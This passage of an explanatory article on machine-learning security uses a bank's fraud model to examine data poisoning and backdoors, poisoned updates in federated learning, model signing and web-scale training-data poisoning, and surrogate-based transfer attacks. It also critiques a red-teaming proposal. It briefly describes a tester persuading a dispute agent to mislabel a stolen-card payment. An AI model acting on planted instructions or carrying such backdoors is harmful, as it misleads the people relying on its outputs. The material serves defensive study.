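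The Exchange separates sabotage, which makes a model fail on regular inputs, from targeted poisoning, which creates a backdoor. Its example of a backdoor is a fraud model that ignores transactions of one specific amount. Sabotage is relatively easy to notice with ordinary tests, but a backdoor is much harder to find because the model contains no readable code for it and testers mostly try normal cases.

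Several of the recommended defences look for suspicious records before training. The bank could flag labels that depart from the usual pattern, or measure how much a batch of records changes the model's performance. Another defence is to train several models on random portions of the data and ignore any whose outputs differ from the rest. This works best when few records are poisoned. If the gang's payments of 41.17 end up in every portion, all the models will learn the same false pattern and none will differ from the rest.

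The Exchange also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. The 250-document study is evidence against relying on this, at least for language models, because the attack still worked when the clean data increased more than twentyfold. A related suggestion, retraining a poisoned model on clean data, has better support because it weakened the language-switching backdoor. The bank would have to test both on its own model, which is far smaller and learns from records instead of prose.

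### Federated learning

Cox's contributions to the OWASP AI Exchange include work on federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data. Contributors write the Exchange's text collectively, so its advice on federated learning may not be hers.

Suppose five banks want to build a shared fraud-detection model but aren't allowed to show one another their customers' payments. A central server sends each bank a copy of the current model. Each bank trains its copy on its own customers' payments and sends the updated model back. The server combines the five versions, often by averaging them, and the process repeats.

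The payment records never leave the five banks, so an intruder at the server would not find them all in one place. Banks in different countries may also find it easier to obey laws against moving personal data across borders. The joint model learns from a wider range of fraud than any one bank sees.

But the altered models contain information about the payments used to train them. The Exchange warns that a dishonest central server could compare the model it sent out with the one it got back and reconstruct some of a bank's data. Adding random noise to the updates makes this harder but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. Thieves also have more places to steal the model from, because copies are sent back and forth and stored on several computers.

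Poisoning becomes harder to prevent as well. Imagine that four honest banks each raise one of the model's weights by 0.2, while an attacker who controls the fifth lowers it by 0.8. The average change is:

(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.8) ÷ 5 = 0

The fifth bank has cancelled out the other four banks' changes. If the server limited every change to 0.2 in either direction, the average would be 0.12, preserving most of the honest banks' contribution. The server still could not inspect the fifth bank's labels, because the arrangement is meant to keep them private. A patient attacker could stay within the limit and shift the model slightly in every round.

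### What a signature on a model shows

A bank that downloads a model can use a digital signature to check whether the file is the one the publisher released, but it also needs to know whether the publisher trained the model on sound data, which a signature can't show.

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) argues that freely available models carry serious risks, some of which attackers have already exploited. An attacker might replace a model with malware, or a publisher might train one on poisoned data. The paper proposes that publishers use Sigstore to sign models and prove certain properties of their datasets.

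To sign a model, the publisher's software computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents, and signs the result under the publisher's identity. The bank computes the hashes again and compares them with the signed ones. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a tool for this, built with OpenSSF, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. In *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), the software company Red Hat describes the check as confirming that a model is exactly what its creators intended, which is true of the file but not necessarily of how the model behaves.

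Signing also has practical gaps. A model comes with configuration files, templates and code that affect how it runs. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers often sign only some of these files, which leaves an attacker free to change the others. Signing the whole release would close that gap, but open model sites rarely require it. A signature also helps only if somebody checks it. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but users have to set up the check on downloads by hand, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026).

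| What went wrong | Does the signature check pass? | What could reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder replaces the weights after release | No | The signature check |
| An intruder edits a file that the publisher left unsigned | Yes | A signature covering the whole release |
| A supplier sells the publisher poisoned data | Yes | Provenance records and tests of the data |
| An employee alters the training code before the run | Yes | Code review and a record of the code used |

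A case from 2026 shows why the data need a separate check. Opponents of AI set up a service called Poison Fountain to damage training data. Website owners can direct AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to the service's text and code, which contain deliberate errors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, examined 322 samples of its output by hand and found errors in 219. They then searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, and found 14 documents from the service in the crawls from January to June 2026.

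The researchers also found that FineWeb, a published training dataset, contained a page crawled in 2025 from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated text. Their findings show that deliberately bad text from a live service had reached an archive used for training. But they found only fourteen documents and one page, and did not train a model to see whether the material did any harm.

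A developer could train a model on those 14 documents, sign it correctly and publish it, and every signature check would pass. Blocking known bad documents by their hashes would not help much either, because Poison Fountain generates new text for each request. Web addresses are more useful for finding these documents. Reddit users had named Poison Fountain and two of the crawler traps that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found in Common Crawl, so a developer who kept the address of every training document could find and remove the ones from those sites. But most of the material, 4,353 documents, came from two sites run by the developer of another crawler trap, Iocaine, and no Reddit post that the researchers collected named those two sites.

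The Exchange recommends keeping such information in a bill of materials, a list of the data, models and software that went into a system. It adds that the list does not block anything until an organisation builds a check that uses it. A bank buying a fraud-detection model could ask the vendor for the list and ask how long it would take to identify every model trained on a source later found to be bad.

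## Testing models against transferred attacks

A fraudster who cannot access a bank's training data can still attack its finished fraud model. He trains his own model on similar payments, finds payments that it wrongly scores as honest, and tries those at the bank. His model is called a surrogate because it stands in for the bank's. If the bank's model also scores one of those payments as honest, the attack has transferred. Because the fraudster tests on his own model, the bank does not see a run of small test payments that could warn it.

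In November 2025, Cox and Bunzel proposed that organisations run this kind of attack on their own models before release. They wanted to give companies a measure of risk, since companies are under pressure from the EU AI Act and new standards to show that their systems are robust. Their paper sets out a framework but reports no experiments. It deals with evasion, so a bank that followed it would not find out whether its labels had been poisoned.

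### Why complete testing is impossible

A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels shows how quickly the number of possible inputs grows. A computer usually stores each pixel as a number from 0 to 255. Changing only the lowest bit moves the brightness by one step, which nobody would see. Each of the 784 pixels can either keep its lowest bit or change it, so the number of variants is:

2^784 ≈ 10^236

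No computer could try all the variants. Most are probably harmless, but a tester needs a better method than trying each one to find out which.

If a model only multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, a tester can find the worst case by moving each pixel in whichever direction lowers the score. This takes 784 steps for a 784-pixel image. The method fails for a deep network because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. Cox and Bunzel also cite a proof that a related problem is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. That proof concerns a different kind of model and its defence against poisoning, so it adds little to the argument about evasion.

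### Choosing the surrogates

Since the bank cannot test everything, it has to choose which surrogates to use for creating attacks. Cox and Bunzel ask for at least three, including one very similar to the bank's model and one very different from it. They expect attacks to transfer more often from similar models, and they include different ones to find attacks that the similar ones would miss.

They measure similarity by centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models respond internally to the same inputs. They describe it in words. The formula for the linear version appears in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023):

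CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X is a table of the first model's responses, with one row for each input and one column for each neuron in a layer. Y is the same table for the second model. Before using the formula, the tester subtracts each column's average from that column. Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. The double bars are the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

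Here is a case with invented numbers. Two models have one neuron each and see the same three payments. The first responds with 1, 2 and 3, and the second with 1, 3 and 2. Subtracting the averages leaves −1, 0, 1 and −1, 1, 0. XᵀY is then 1, while XᵀX and YᵀY are both 2, so:

CKA = 1² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.25

If the second model had responded with 3, 2 and 1, the score would have been a perfect 1, even though the order is reversed. CKA measures whether two models represent the same payments as similar, but later layers can turn those similarities into different decisions. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the models make the same mistakes.

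Cox and Bunzel suggest counting a surrogate as similar if it scores about 0.55 or above and as different if it scores about 0.35 or below. They took these figures from Klause and Bunzel (2025). *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* compared 20 image networks, whose similarity scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.57, with an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Both thresholds are two standard deviations from the average, so if the scores followed a bell curve, only about 2.3 per cent of pairs would lie beyond each one. A team that picked one of the 20 networks as its target would then find, on average, 0.4 similar surrogates among the other 19. It would often have to train its own surrogates or relax the threshold. Cox and Bunzel tell users to adjust the figures to their own field.

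The score also depends on how the team calculates it. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that rescaling or duplicating features can change linear CKA even when two networks agree on what matters for the task. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the usual estimate can be too high when there are few inputs, though a corrected version exists. A bank that scored one surrogate on 100 payments and another on 10,000 could put them in the wrong groups.

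The proposal has two gaps. Cox and Bunzel want surrogates whose weaknesses don't overlap, but their formal definition compares each surrogate only with the target. Two surrogates could both differ from the bank's model and still be nearly identical to each other, in which case the second adds little. Cox and Bunzel also say that existing methods lack risk estimates made before training, or even at the design stage. But CKA needs a trained model's responses, so they leave that goal to future work on measures based on a network's architecture.

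### From transfer rates to an estimate of risk

The last step is regression, which means fitting a rule that predicts one quantity from others. Cox and Bunzel mention it in their abstract and conclusion but do not give a formula or say which data to fit.

The simplest version would be a straight line. Suppose the bank builds four surrogates, prepares 100 attacks on each, and counts how many also fool its own model. All the numbers are invented:

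| Surrogate | CKA with the bank's model | Group | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | Different | 20 of 100 |
| B | 0.35 | Different | 31 of 100 |
| C | 0.55 | Similar | 49 of 100 |
| D | 0.60 | Similar | 60 of 100 |

The best-fitting line is:

transfer rate in per cent = 120 × CKA − 14

For a new surrogate with a CKA of 0.45, the line predicts that 40 per cent of attacks will transfer. The bank should build such a surrogate and check this before relying on the estimate. If 65 of its 100 attacks transfer, similarity alone is a poor guide. The bank should also give more weight to the highest rate than to the average, because a fraudster can use whichever surrogate works best. To calculate an expected loss from any of these rates, it would still need to estimate how many people will try and how much each success would cost.

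Klause and Bunzel ran experiments of this kind, with mixed results. They predicted transfer rates with a decision tree, a model that applies a series of yes-or-no tests, using each pair's similarity score and the number of layers in each network. For attacks meant to produce a chosen wrong answer, the tree's predictions were within one percentage point of the true transfer rate 8 per cent of the time, and its squared error was slightly worse than always predicting the average. For the black-box attacks in this group, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, the predictions were that close 96 per cent of the time.

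The good result is less impressive than it looks, because those black-box attacks transferred at an average rate of 94 per cent, with a standard deviation of just 3 points. Even so, the tree did far better than guessing the average, and Klause and Bunzel could not explain why. It may have learned to recognise the networks by their layer counts, since they split the pairs at random and the same networks appeared in both the training and the test data. A bank's new model would not be in the training data, so a fairer test would leave one network out entirely and predict the attacks on it.

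They found no consistent link between similarity and transfer. The most similar pair, SqueezeNet and MNASNet, had one of the lowest transfer rates for black-box attacks. Size seemed to matter more: transferred attacks succeeded 87 per cent of the time against the large RegNet_X_32GF and 68 per cent against the small SqueezeNet. Cox and Bunzel nevertheless cite this work as demonstrating that CKA scores are effective for estimating the success of black-box attacks, and Cox described it to GlobalDots as something of a "major breakthrough". It is better described as a promising result for a few attacks on image networks.

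### The figure of 25 dimensions

In her May 2026 newsletter, Cox complained that critics had demanded proof of "her" claim about a 25-dimensional adversarial subspace. She is right that the claim isn't hers, and her paper with Bunzel credits its source, *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017).

Their dimensions are independent directions in which someone can change an input to fool a model. The researchers calculated the gradient for an image, which is the direction of change that raises the model's error fastest. They then looked for as many directions as possible that were at right angles to one another and still followed the gradient closely enough to cause a mistake. If each direction must keep at least a fraction α of the gradient's effect, the maximum number is 1 ÷ α², rounded down and limited by the number of pixels. With α = 0.2, that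 gives 25. If the attacker may change the image more, a smaller α is enough, so more directions can work.

They allowed a fairly large change. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, it would shift each one by about 18 per cent of its full range, or some 45 times as far as changing the lowest bit. The results varied a great deal between models:

| Models tested | Task | Directions that fooled the first model | Directions that also fooled the second |
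|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected networks | Handwritten digits | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Two convolutional networks | Handwritten digits | 15.18 | 2.24 |
| Two fully connected networks | Detecting Android malware | 42 | 22 |

These figures are averages over many inputs, and the team used a different search method for the malware models. The well-known figure of 25 is in the first row. The figure for convolutional networks, the type Klause and Bunzel studied, was about two.

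Tramèr and colleagues tested no language models. Attacks may well transfer between language models, but the number 25 doesn't measure how often they do. Attacks on text also differ from attacks on images, because an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but has to replace a word with another word. *How (not) to hack AI?*, an abstract from a machine learning workshop, points out that people can create harmful inputs far more easily for language models than for image classifiers.

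In one test in the 2017 work, attacks also failed to transfer. The team changed two central pixels of each digit image to add a pattern that one type of model could use and another could not. Both models remained easy to fool directly, but attacks made on either one failed against the other. A model that is vulnerable to direct attack may therefore resist attacks made on a surrogate. Cox, by contrast, told GlobalDots that attacks made on a surrogate "most likely transfer".

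### Can the method map a model?

Cox and Bunzel call comprehensive mapping of adversarial risk impractical and mapping the subspaces "likely infeasible". They propose using surrogates instead. Six months later, Cox wrote of the same method: "Any AI system can be mapped this way." She told GlobalDots only that it lets researchers "start to maybe map this a little bit".

The statements are compatible if "map" in the newsletter means a record of which attacks transferred from which surrogates. A bank could usefully keep such a record for its fraud model. But the newsletter also refers to literally mapping the subspaces, which can't be done with a few surrogates. When an attack transfers from a very different model, the tester has found one input that fools both models. Cox told GlobalDots that the tester has then found a boundary, but locating one would require finding where the attack stops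 working and repeating this in a great many directions.

The claim about "any AI system" also goes further than the evidence, which comes from image networks. Cox partly concedes this in the same newsletter, saying that CKA has given promising results on some models in certain circumstances and that other systems may need another measure. The paper's more modest claim is safer to rely on.

### The dispute over red teaming

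Cox contrasts her method with "prompt spraying", her term for sending a language model thousands of prompts and blocking those that cause trouble. She says her method is faster and cheaper, but she gives no comparison of times or costs. She also says that her method, unlike prompt spraying, is mathematically defensible. In the GlobalDots interview, she added that publishing collections of successful prompts helps real attackers.

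Her main point is sound, since a company that blocks 500 bad prompts has learned little about the ones it didn't try. But testing with prompts can have a mathematical basis. If a team draws 3,000 prompts at random from a defined collection and none succeeds, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 0.1 per cent of the collection would succeed. However, attackers don't draw at random from the team's collection. Cox's method has the same weakness, because attackers don't have to use the bank's surrogates either.

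Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues support part of her complaint in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They argue that people often draw unsupported conclusions from attack success rates because they compare unlike things. Suppose an attack works on 5 per cent of independent tries. A tester who counts each try separately reports 5 per cent, while one who counts an attack as successful if any of ten tries works reports about 40 per cent for the same model. A bank using surrogates would also have to set rules for counting successes, since a transfer rate is an attack success rate.

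Cox also objects to the name "AI red teaming" and would prefer "AI security testing". Others share her doubts. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* says that terms borrowed from cybersecurity do not fit AI perfectly, and Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, asked what the term means and how the practice relates to ordinary red teaming. Cox told GlobalDots that, as she understood it, people began to speak of red teaming AI after generative AI took off in 2022, but Microsoft had set up an AI red team in 2018. That team at first looked for ordinary security flaws and evasion attacks on predictive models.

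An experienced red team would probably answer that it never set out to count every attack. It starts from what a product can do and who could be harmed, then tries what a real attacker would try, which is often just a well-chosen sentence. One success proves that a weakness exists. If a tester persuades the bank's dispute agent to label a stolen-card payment as honest, the bank can remove the agent's permission to write labels, which stops every prompt that relies on that permission, including those nobody has thought of. A surrogate test of the underlying model would not have revealed that the agent had the permission.

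This is a good answer, but it defends careful red teaming and does little to rebut Cox's criticism of prompt spraying. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that current practice focuses too much on flaws in individual models and that teams should examine the whole development process and the people around it. Cox's advice to begin with a threat model would lead a red team in the same direction. For the bank, the sensible course is to use surrogates on the fraud model, where it can count how many attacks transfer, and human testers on the agent.

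Cox does not name the people who dismissed her paper, and named critics are hard to find in print. In one friendly published response, *Beyond Mapping Adversarial Subspaces*, Truong calls surrogate testing essential but insufficient, because a system in use may take in hostile inputs and become more vulnerable after the test. Truong proposes architectural changes: checking the data passed between a model's layers, restricting access to its internal workings, and cleanly separating one user's session from the next.

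Truong presents no experiments, and the article promotes Truong's own security products. The argument is also too broad, since a hostile input does not change a model with fixed weights. It does apply to systems that keep a memory or retrain on what users send them. The bank's fraud model retrains every week, so a transfer rate measured in January describes a model that the bank has replaced several times by March. The bank would have to repeat the test regularly, and using the same surrogates and attacks each time would show whether a new model was easier to fool.
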